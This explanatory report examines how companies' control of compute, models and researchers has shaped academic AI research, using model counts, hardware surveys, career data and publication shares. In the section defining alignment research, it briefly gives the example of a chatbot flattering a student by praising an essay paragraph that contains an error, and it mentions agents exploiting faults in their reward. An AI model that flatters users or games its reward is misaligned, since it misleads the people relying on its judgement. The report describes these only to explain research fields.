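# How company dominance of AI research has affected what academics study

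## What does it mean to say that companies dominate AI research?

Most of the world's research in artificial intelligence (AI) takes place at universities and at companies that build AI systems to sell or to use in their own products. Companies now train almost all of the leading models, hire most new PhDs in the field and write many of its most cited papers, though universities still publish more papers in total. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the companies' share of notable models in 2024 at 90 percent. Notable models are those that Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists in its database for a state-of-the-art result, historical importance, heavy citation or wide use. The most capable general-purpose models come from a smaller group of companies called frontier developers, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

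Whether this dominance has changed what academics study is a separate question. Companies can dominate research whether a professor ignores their work, builds on it, tests it, or gives up a question because of it. It helps to start with how developers make a model, because each step requires different resources and universities lack some of them much more than others.

### How developers make a model

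A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights to reduce errors in its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

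The work begins with data, which takes a lot of labour to collect and prepare. Developers and hired data workers gather text, images and sound from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a form that a network can learn from.

Then comes pre-training, the first large training run. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The reason for so many chips is arithmetic. Researchers measure compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for language models is

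compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take some 475 years over it. Ten thousand such chips would take about 17 days, if nothing broke. Things do break, and engineers then have to find the fault and often restart the job by hand. A university group that somehow got hold of the chips might still lack the people to keep them running.

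Post-training turns the resulting "base model" into a usable assistant or agent. It needs less compute than pre-training but a great deal of human work. Developers train the model further on chosen datasets. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers can reward correct results directly.

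According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. This is fairly good news for universities, because adapting an existing model costs far less than pre-training a new one. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. But this technique, called distillation, requires a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot by itself produce models more capable than the best existing ones.

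The last stage is deployment, when the developer combines the model with other components, such as a chat window, web search and filters for harmful content, and offers the whole system to users. Running the system also takes compute, and engineers use users' feedback to correct and update it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, examine them and retrain them. But academics can usually only send questions to a closed model and read its answers, which rules out a good deal of research even for those with large grants.

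### Inputs and outputs

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson distinguish the inputs to research (compute, data and skilled people) from its outputs (models, papers and citations). According to MIT IDE's summary, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, they argue that companies increasingly hold the inputs and that their influence on the outputs is growing as a result.

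*What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, which the same researchers wrote for Brookings, explains why each input matters. Larger models need more data, and companies with large user bases collect it through their ordinary business. WhatsApp users alone sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. People matter because much of the know-how in deep learning is unwritten and comes from running many experiments, so a university loses that knowledge when a researcher leaves.

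Having more inputs, such as compute, does not guarantee more research output. A company may use most of its compute to serve customers and publish little, and a university group with few chips can still prove a theorem, design a test or interview users. A single input can also be measured in more than one way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) distinguishes owning a supercomputer from having access to one, because researchers can rent from cloud companies.

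Whether companies dominate research output also depends on the measure. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that academics wrote more papers on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) than company researchers did, but that the two institutions with the most papers were Google and Microsoft. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a pattern in which companies publish fewer papers than universities but receive more citations per paper. Even among companies, *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compares citations, training runs and algorithms separately. Paper totals also depend on how one counts a paper that a professor and a Google employee wrote together.

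Some company outputs appear in none of these counts. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* gives the example of PyTorch and TensorFlow, software from Meta and Google that academics widely use for free. A doctoral student may rely on company software every day but rarely cite a company paper.

Companies largely dominate AI research in compute and leading models, but not in number of papers.

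### How the balance shifted

In 2000, only 22 percent of papers at leading AI conferences had a company co-author, Brookings reports. Eastwood writes that academia and industry split AI research fairly evenly until the early 2000s, but he does not say by what measure. His description fits resources better than publications. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that before 2010 the compute used for milestone systems doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved, so a laboratory with a steady budget could more or less keep up.

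Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, ended that. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two gaming graphics cards. This academic breakthrough was cheap, but the compute used for milestone systems then began to double about every six months, a tenfold rise in 20 months. If chips only doubled in value for money over the same period, spending had to grow fivefold. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) dates the growing presence of large technology firms at the main AI conferences from 2012. Elite universities increased their presence too, so universities did not all follow the same trend.

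Another shift came in late 2015 with AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn reward. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that from then on, large companies trained a class of models that needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as others from the same years. They acknowledge that they decided by intuition which models belonged to that class, and that the data can be interpreted in other ways.

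Language models became dominant after 2018. They were built on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In 2018 OpenAI and Google each pre-trained a transformer on large amounts of general text and then adapted it to particular tasks. Google released the weights of its model, BERT, and academics began using it immediately. OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 followed in 2020, but outsiders could use it only through the company's interface. ChatGPT brought such models to the general public in late 2022.

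*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes this history as starting with intellectual foundations laid in universities, with companies later taking over frontier research. That is true of neural networks in general, but not of the transformer, which came from basic research inside a company and went almost directly into company products.

### Alignment research and safety research

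Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to check an essay for errors, and it praises a paragraph that contains a plain factual error. It does this because people gave higher marks during training to answers that flattered them. A researcher who studies why this kind of training, called RLHF, produces flattery, or how to train the flattery away, is doing alignment research.

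Safety research is work on preventing harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, robustness (whether a system keeps working in odd or hostile conditions), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a network) and evaluation. For example, a car whose camera mistakes a stop sign with stickers on it for a speed-limit sign is dangerous even if its designers gave it the right goal, so making the camera harder to fool is safety research.

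When the research happens and who does it also matter. Pre-deployment research studies a model under laboratory conditions before release, while post-deployment research studies its behaviour and effects in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. An independent evaluation is a test by people who neither work for the developer nor answer to it. An audit is an independent evaluation that checks a system, or a developer's claims about it, against a stated standard. A developer can test its own model at any time, but outsiders usually have to wait for the release or ask for permission.

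### Research agendas and how papers record them

A research agenda is the set of questions that a person, group or field works on, and the priority each question gets. Nobody can observe an agenda directly, so researchers usually study papers instead, which record dates, authors, employers and references. Measuring research through such records is called bibliometrics. For a whole field, the simplest method is to sort papers by topic and count them year by year.

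Researchers have more exact ways to measure how individual scientists change topics. *Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021) used publication records to measure how much the research direction of more than 14,000 physics authors had changed. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) looks at how scientists move back and forth between topics over a career. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) explains that how often a scientist switches topics and how far she moves are separate quantities, and that a study measuring only one of them can mislead.

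One way to measure how far a researcher's work has moved between two periods is to list the share of their output on each topic in the first period, *a*, and the second, *b*, and compute the cosine distance, 1 − (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|). The result is 0 when the mix of topics is the same and 1 when the two periods share no topics. Someone who goes from 80 percent deep reinforcement learning and 20 percent language models to 10 and 90 percent has moved about 0.65. A field can make the same move even when no individual does, if older researchers keep their topics and every new doctoral student starts on language models.

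Papers show what researchers worked on, which may not be what they thought most worth doing. In *What's Worth Knowing?*, Andre and Falk (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 economists and found a gap between what economists study and what they think is worth studying. They attribute it partly to economists choosing projects they expect colleagues to reward. AI researchers may differ, but *Research topic choice*, a review of work from several fields by Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), also treats the choice of topic as part of a scientist's competitive strategy. A count of papers also misses research that nobody took up. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2009), in *Undone Science*, use the title phrase for research that scientists leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored, often while groups outside science are asking for it.

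### Pursue, defer, abandon

Academics pursue a question when they keep working on it, defer to companies when they leave it to those working on it, and abandon it when they drop it, whether or not anyone else takes it up.

Academics' pursuit of a question is the easiest to observe. If they are still pursuing it, academic-only teams keep publishing on it and new students join those teams. A team is academic-only if every author has a university affiliation and none has a company affiliation. Joint papers with companies are weaker evidence, because the company may have picked the topic.

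Deferral is harder to establish. Academics have to publish fewer papers on the question while companies continue to work on it, and there has to be evidence that the two are connected, such as an interview or survey in which academics give the company work as their reason for leaving. Without that evidence, the pattern could be coincidence. Companies also don't publish everything, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether anyone is still working on the question. The most convincing evidence would be academics returning to a subject after a company closed the team researching it.

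Academics abandon a question when they stop studying it, whether companies are studying it, have dropped it or never took it up. This need not be a loss, since researchers abandon questions that they have answered or that turn out to be badly posed. Abandonment is also easy to infer wrongly, because academics may carry a question over to a new kind of system and rename it, and a search for the old keyword will then find almost nothing.

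Growth in the rest of the field can create the same false impression. Suppose academics published 200 safety papers in 2018, including 50 on how to stop game-playing agents from exploiting faults in their reward, and 2,000 in 2024, including 150 on that topic. The topic's share would have fallen from 25 percent to 7.5 percent even though the number of papers on it had tripled. If 40 of the 45 people who wrote the 50 papers in 2018 were still publishing on the topic in 2024, academics would still be pursuing it, and most newcomers would have chosen other topics. If the number of papers had instead fallen to 10, and most of the original authors were now writing about chatbots, it would be fair to guess that academics had either deferred the topic or abandoned it. The paper counts would not show which, let alone whether the companies were the cause.

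## How large is the gap in computing power and models?

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI counted for 2025. Joint teams of companies and universities made 5, a university alone made 1, and other organisations made 2. These figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, which used a copy of Epoch's database from 12 February 2026. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The report also credits Tsinghua University in Beijing with four, so the university must have made at least three of those with partners outside academia. Notable models from academic-only teams have become very rare. Epoch found none for 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

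### How Epoch chooses its models

Epoch AI's staff select the models by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the resulting list is not a census. A model now qualifies if it has 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, or a training cost above both $1 million and 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far. Staff can add others at their discretion.

The user and training-cost thresholds for counting a model as notable favour companies almost by definition. Few university groups have a product that a million people could use every month. A model that qualifies on cost alone is included because somebody could afford to train it, so citing it as evidence that companies have more compute would be circular.

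Timing probably also lowers the academic count for 2025, which may still rise. Universities' models can qualify most easily through citations, but a model from late 2025 could hardly have collected the required 5,000 by the following February. (Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* set the threshold at only 1,000.) Epoch also aims to add the leading laboratories' biggest releases within days, while less prominent models can take months to appear. Even if Epoch added 20 more academic models, companies would still have 76 percent of the total.

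Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, tried to correct for this bias in an earlier version of the data, which held about 650 models. They excluded models that qualified only through wide use or a prominent deployment, because many of these, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, came from companies. They kept models with a state-of-the-art result, historical importance, or citations in the top tenth for machine-learning papers of the same five-year period. Comparing papers only with others from the same period makes it easier for recent work to qualify. The correction is sensible but incomplete, since a state-of-the-art result may itself depend on having more chips.

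### The largest models since 2010

Counts of notable models don't account for model size. In their 2023 *Science* article, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson looked at the ten largest models of each year and found that companies' share rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. These are three-year averages, so 96 percent means roughly 29 models out of 30. The three researchers measured size by the number of weights, which is only a rough guide to compute.

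Besiroglu and colleagues instead used estimates of compute to study a wider group, the quarter of models that took the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced around 65 percent of these models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. The share from company-only teams reached about 81 percent in 2022. Joint academic and company teams have produced about a fifth of these models since 2012, so academics' involvement in large models has fallen less than the drop from 65 to 10 percent suggests.

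The gap was widest for models that learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text or images, which include all large language models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest such model from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, which works on protein sequences, was trained using supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, but with less than 1 percent of the compute used for the largest company model. Besiroglu and colleagues add that Chinese research organisations, with generous state support, trained a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry, so the divide may be narrower in China.

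These two studies agree, but they are not independent, because both rely on the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues built. That dataset later grew into the Epoch database behind the AI Index, so any bias in how it was first compiled could affect both studies and the index. Evidence about hardware is a useful check because much of it comes from other sources.

### The hardware that researchers report

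Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware in papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. On average, the hardware reported by teams with a company author was about five times as powerful as that of teams without one. Around 30 percent of the company-affiliated teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

The number of papers behind this comparison is unclear. The figure's caption gives 2,333, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, and the researchers could work out the compute for only 109 models. The factor of five is therefore rough. It also doesn't separate access from need, since a team that reports two chips may have needed only two. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academic research is more varied and often needs little compute.

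Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in a larger and newer study, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They searched 13,921 papers from three leading language technology conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, for mentions of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI researchers use. They calculated each paper's computing capacity by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest set-up by the peak speed of that type. Papers with a company author reported about 85 percent more capacity than other papers of the same year, conference and topic. Only 38.5 percent of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs, but papers with company authors were about as likely to do so as the rest.

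Part of the difference between 85 percent and a factor of five probably comes from method. Chen and colleagues compared papers on the same topic, which removes any gap caused by companies choosing topics that need more compute. They also used logarithms, so a few enormous clusters could not raise the company figure as much as they would in a plain average.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* likewise found no significant difference in the number of GPUs between academic and company papers. Accepted papers used a median of four. However, companies dominated the top of the range when the researchers measured total speed instead of counting chips. The study also found that the published GPU counts used in such comparisons can be unreliable. For 140 papers, the researchers compared the published count with the first author's survey answer. In 46 percent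 of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15 percent fewer. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper. If company teams, with more chips to spare, run more of these unreported experiments, the published figures understate the gap.

Conference papers leave out most of the work at the leading AI companies. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used to train several of their most resource-intensive models, or how long the training took. Comparisons based on conference papers therefore mostly cover ordinary company researchers and ordinary academics, and the gap between those two groups is real but fairly modest.

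### Who owns the largest machines

The gap is much wider in ownership of supercomputers. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies held less than 40 percent of total computing performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The combined share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The universities' share must be smaller than that, because governments own some of the largest public machines. The biggest known public system in March 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI.

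The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. The true company share is probably higher than the dataset shows, because companies publish less about their machines than public owners do.

The performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year from 2019 to early 2025, compared with 1.9 for the leading public ones. Over six years, that difference widened the gap about eightfold. Ordinary researchers' hardware also improved quickly, but it still fell further behind the largest company machines. In the papers Chen and colleagues studied, median capacity rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

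### What university researchers can use

Ownership figures don't measure how many chips a doctoral student can get for an experiment, so several groups have asked researchers directly. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) covered people who work on language technology in universities and companies. Of the respondents, 62 percent had access to fewer than 8 GPUs and only 2.2 percent to 1,000 or more. The survey also found large disparities within each sector.

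*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Most were doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's equipment at 3 out of 5 or lower. Some complained of waiting two or three days for a free GPU, and 41 percent said their cluster could not run one job across several machines.

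Renting computing power from a cloud company is an alternative, but 85 percent had no budget for it. Renting can also cost much more than buying. A machine with eight Nvidia A100s, a common type of data-centre GPU, cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

The survey's fifty respondents were volunteers who answered a call on Twitter, on Slack or by word of mouth, so it is weak evidence about academia as a whole. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still relied on it in 2026, which suggests that nobody has yet done a better survey. Newer evidence from papers is reasonably consistent with it. The A100 was still the most common GPU in the 2025 papers that Chen and colleagues examined, and the median capacity that year equaled about four A100s.

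Computing power varies widely between universities, which a typical figure doesn't show. One professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer graphics cards. A Swiss respondent was expecting a public system with 10,000 of Nvidia's newer H100s for the country's universities to share. In Australia, *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found that three universities and CSIRO, the national science agency, held about 74 percent of the GPU capacity at research institutions.

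### A training run on four chips

How long would a typical university set-up need to train a large model from scratch? The calculation is

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation),

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It rests on these assumptions:

- The run takes 10²³ FLOP, the level above which Epoch AI calls a model large-scale. By the rule of thumb for language models, that is enough for 7 billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens.
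- The group has four A100s, each with a peak speed of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the figure that Khandelwal and colleagues use.
- Utilisation is 40 percent, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes for the largest training runs.
- The chips work on this job alone, day and night, without a fault, and the first attempt succeeds.

The answer is 10²³ ÷ (4 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4), which is about 200 million seconds, or 6.4 years. The table gives the same calculation for other runs, and for a much better-equipped group with eight H100s, each with a peak speed of 7.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Pythia is a family of open models that researchers often use for experiments.

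| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 44 days | 9 days |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 1.3 × 10²² | 10 months | 2 months |
| Epoch's large-scale threshold | 10²³ | 6.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 380 years | 78 years |

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training the smaller Pythia model on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings, close to the 44 days in the first row, and only 18 days with the best combination of efficiency methods. They extrapolated from a few timed training steps. The 18-day figure may be optimistic because, by their own estimate of the compute, the chips would have to run at about 98 percent of peak speed. Even at full peak speed, the 10²³ run would take two and a half years on four A100s.

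At the same 40 percent utilisation, Colossus could in principle do that run in about 21 minutes. A university group willing to take 30 days would need about 310 A100s. At the $19,000 each that Khandelwal and colleagues quote, the chips alone would cost nearly $6 million.

Few academics attempt anything of the kind. In the 2024 survey, 17 percent of respondents said they pre-trained models, and those models had fewer than a billion weights. Between 70 and 80 percent used their GPUs to adapt or run existing models, or to train small ones.

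## Where do AI researchers work, and what changes when they leave universities?

Academics who want more computing power than their university has can take a job at a company, usually for much higher pay. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked the jobs of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent by 2019.

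### How the study tracked researchers

Akcigit and colleagues linked a large database of academic papers to the US Census Bureau's employment records, which show each worker's employer and earnings every quarter. They matched 63 percent of the author entries on papers to a person in those records. Most earlier studies inferred researchers' employers from the affiliations on their papers, a method that fails when someone joins a company and stops publishing.

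The study counted people as AI researchers from their first paper onwards if the field they had published in most was one of seven, including machine learning, computer vision and mathematical optimisation. It classified colleges and universities as academia and all other employers as industry, including hospitals and non-profit laboratories. People with two jobs were classified by the better-paid one, so a professor who earned more from a company than from her university counted as working in industry.

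The 68 percent is easy to misread because, under these definitions, it includes someone who published one paper on computer vision as a student and now writes software for a bank. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27 to 32 percent.

The number of the study's AI researchers working at universities roughly tripled, from about 3,800 around 2000 to about 12,000 around 2020. The number in industry grew faster over the same period, from 3,500 to 22,500, so companies came to employ most AI researchers.

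### The pay gap

In 2021, an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of earnings in industry made $1.94 million, compared with $392,000 at the same percentile in academia. In 2001, the figures were $595,000 and $301,000. All amounts are in 2015 dollars. The gap at the top is probably even wider, because the records leave out capital gains and unexercised stock options.

Most researchers face a much smaller gap. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged $113,000 in industry and $77,000 in academia. The academic averages include some doctoral students, whose pay is low. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22 percent in real terms over the two decades. Akcigit and colleagues attribute much of this to a growing share of students and adjunct teachers, so professors' pay may have fallen much less, if at all.

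### Who leaves

About 2.2 percent of academic AI researchers moved to industry each year around 2010, and 3.4 percent in the early 2020s. Most of those who moved were young. In 2021, 6.6 percent of academic researchers under 40 left, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 40 or over. Many of the younger people who left were probably students who had finished their doctorates, since the data include anyone with a published paper and a paid university job.

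After 2017, more of the young researchers who left universities went to large, established firms, which the study defines as having at least 1,000 employees and being at least 20 years old. Akcigit and colleagues link this to the transformer, which favoured companies with large amounts of data and computing power. The definition may also explain some of the increase, because Google didn't meet the age threshold until 2018.

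*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) used the affiliations listed on papers to study which academics leave. Of about 60,700 researchers, 8 percent had moved from a university to a company. This is much lower than the American employment records suggest, partly because the study required at least five years of publication data, which excludes many people who left early and stopped publishing.

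Companies tended to hire academics who were early in their careers and highly cited. In any given year, academics who published on deep learning were about 75 percent more likely to leave for a company than those who did not. The difference shrank to about 19 percent once Jurowetzki and colleagues accounted for citations, number of papers and co-authors. Companies' demand for deep learning researchers was therefore largely a demand for highly cited people. Elite universities lost the most. A quarter of the AI researchers who left the five top-ranked institutions for another job went to companies.

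Departures can matter out of proportion to their number. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites a study of North American publications in which the researchers who moved to industry between 2000 and 2018 accounted for 19 percent of all AI citations.

### Where new PhDs go

The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took company jobs rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020, according to the 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. Stanford HAI has newer figures for the United States and Canada. The percentages below are shares of the graduates who went into industry, academia or government.

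| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share | Academic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% | 47% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63% | 34% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% | 28% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% | 22% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% | 33% |

In Stanford HAI's data, the share going to industry has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2022, because the number going to industry stayed nearly flat while the number taking academic jobs almost doubled. Its summary says instead that the share stayed flat. Stanford HAI argues that the trend challenges the idea of a brain drain. The direction has changed, but two years is a short period and a first academic job may be a temporary research post.

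The figures come from a yearly survey of university departments. On average, 73 percent of US institutions respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the latest edition, suggests that the return to academia may already have ended. Industry's share of new PhDs in all areas of computing fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. AI is the largest specialty among these PhDs, but AI graduates may have chosen differently from the rest. The association also lacked a job destination for 28 percent of the 2025 graduates from US universities.

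Universities may soon have fewer computing PhDs to retain, regardless of what companies do. New doctoral enrolment in computer science fell by 15 percent in 2025 in the departments that the association has followed since 2020. AAU, a group of leading research universities, also reports a 15 percent fall in doctoral admissions across major US research universities, which it attributes to uncertainty about federal funding.

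### What changes after a move

Akcigit and colleagues also measured how researchers' output changed when they left for industry. They compared leavers with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university, because people who change jobs may differ from those who stay. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018. The study included only leavers who had spent the previous four years in academia and then remained in industry for four years, so its results apply to lasting moves.

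Three years after the move, academics who had left universities wrote about 65 percent fewer papers a year than the comparison group and obtained 530 percent more patents. These percentages are calculated as *e*^*β* − 1, from estimated coefficients (*β*) of −1.04 for papers and 1.84 for patents. The leavers' earnings were 63 percent higher than those of academics who had changed universities.

The percentage increase in patents is large partly because leavers had so few before moving. They averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year, and applying the percentages to those averages gives about 0.7 papers and 0.4 patents after the move. That is a loss of more than one paper a year and a gain of about one patent every three years. The patent estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about twice to 18 times as many patents, while the interval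 for the fall in papers is 57 to 71 percent.

The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the leavers moved, which supports the view that moving to industry caused the fall in papers. But leavers had already published less than the comparison group, which averaged 3.39 papers a year, and some may have chosen industry because they were tired of writing papers. The data end in 2021, so they cannot show whether the fall has become steeper as leading companies have grown more secretive.

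Jurowetzki and colleagues paired each researcher who left academia with a similar one who stayed, and compared their citations. Those who left initially rose about 8 percentile points in the yearly citation ranking relative to their counterparts, but then lost about 0.7 points a year. At that rate, the advantage would disappear after roughly a decade.

Neither study measured whether researchers who left universities changed topics. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that future researchers compare the content of each person's papers before and after the move. They also describe a clash between a company's interests and a researcher's choice of topic. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after disagreeing with senior managers about a paper on the risks of large language models.

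### How departures could change university research

Departures change what academics study only if they affect the people who remain or the students who arrive later. Suppose a professor studies how learning agents exploit faults in their reward, then leaves for a company. Her doctoral students may follow her, change topic or finish under someone who knows the subject less well. If the department replaces her with a specialist in language models, nobody there will train new students in her subject.

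Students sometimes follow their supervisors to industry. When Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto sold his start-up to Google in 2013, two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, moved there with him. But established academics don't leave often. At the 2021 rate, a department with 20 AI researchers aged 40 or over would lose one to industry every four or five years. Universities probably lose far more future supervisors, who leave soon after their doctorates, than current ones.

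There is some evidence that a professor's departure affects the people left behind. Jurowetzki and colleagues cite work by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that entrepreneurship declined in departments whose AI professors had left for industry. But students who start fewer companies may still write theses on the same topics.

When a researcher leaves, the university can also lose a course. Colleagues can usually cover an introductory class in machine learning, but an advanced seminar may depend on one person. Students who never take that seminar are less likely to write a thesis on its subject. These effects are plausible, but neither Akcigit and colleagues nor Jurowetzki and colleagues looked at which courses universities stopped teaching.

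Companies may influence which topics students choose even when no professor leaves. Students who expect to apply for company jobs have a reason to choose topics that companies hire for, and about two-thirds of new AI PhDs now take such jobs. This could explain why deep-learning researchers leave at a higher rate, but companies may instead be recruiting from a field that students chose for its scientific promise, or researchers may be leaving because they need more computing power. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data and acknowledge that they could not separate a researcher's preference for industry from the attraction of its resources. A survey asking students why they chose their topics would be better evidence.

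Some professors work for a company without leaving their university. This can give them data and computing power that the university lacks, but it may also draw their research and their students' projects towards the company's problems. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021, while the share of earnings from secondary jobs rose from 6.3 to 7.6 percent. The true figures are higher because the employment records omit income from consulting contracts. The records also don't cover what these academics studied, or whether they would have studied it anyway. Company grants may also influence what academics study, but they don't appear in employment records.

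Researchers have measured departures from universities, pay, second jobs and the output of those who leave. They have barely measured whether these departures change thesis topics or courses.

### People who come back

Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70 percent of academics who moved to industry were still there five years later, which suggests that a sizeable minority returned. Jurowetzki and colleagues also found that some researchers moved from companies to universities, though fewer than moved the other way. Moves between academic institutions remained the most common.

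People who return to universities may bring back skills that are hard to learn there, such as how to keep a large training run going or how a model fails once millions of people use it. This could help safety research, since academics who have seen such failures are better placed to choose which ones to study. They may also bring back a company's view of which problems matter. To find out, one could compare their later papers with those of similar academics who never left.

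Fei-Fei Li, for example, took leave from Stanford to lead Google Cloud's AI work, then returned and co-founded Stanford HAI. The institute's yearly report now tracks how many new AI PhDs go to companies.

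## Do companies also lead in publications?

Universities write most AI papers, but company papers receive more citations on average and are more common at leading conferences. On several measures, the companies' share has fallen since about 2021. Some of that fall may come from companies holding papers back, and some from how researchers calculate the share.

### What counts as a company paper

If three university researchers and one Google employee write a paper with a university researcher as first author, the counting rule determines whether it is a company paper.

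| Rule | Credit to companies | Credit to universities |
|---|---|---|
| Any author: full credit to every sector with an author on the paper | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional authorship: credit in proportion to the number of authors | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| First author: full credit to the first author's sector | 0 | 1 |
| Single sector: joint papers go into a category of their own | 0 | 0 |

The rule for deciding which papers count as company papers can change the direction of a trend as well as its size. If companies wrote all their papers alone one year and all of them with professors the next, the number of papers with at least one company author could stay the same, while the number with only company authors would fall to zero.

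Fractional authorship divides citations in the same way. If the example paper received 100 citations, Google would get 25. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* used this method to compare five companies with six American universities on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). Before the adjustment, the universities had 6,104 papers and the companies had 2,157. The adjustment reduced these counts to 3,578 and 1,527, raising the companies' share from 26 to 30 percent. The universities lost more credit, probably because their papers had more co-authors from other institutions.

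The method gives a student who ran every experiment the same credit as a colleague who commented on a draft. It also requires a single affiliation for each author, so someone with posts at both Stanford and Google can count for only one.

### Shares of papers

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications for 2024. Among those with known affiliations, universities produced 68.1 percent, government institutions 12.4 percent and companies 11.5 percent. Companies had a larger share in the United States (24.6 percent) and China (18 percent).

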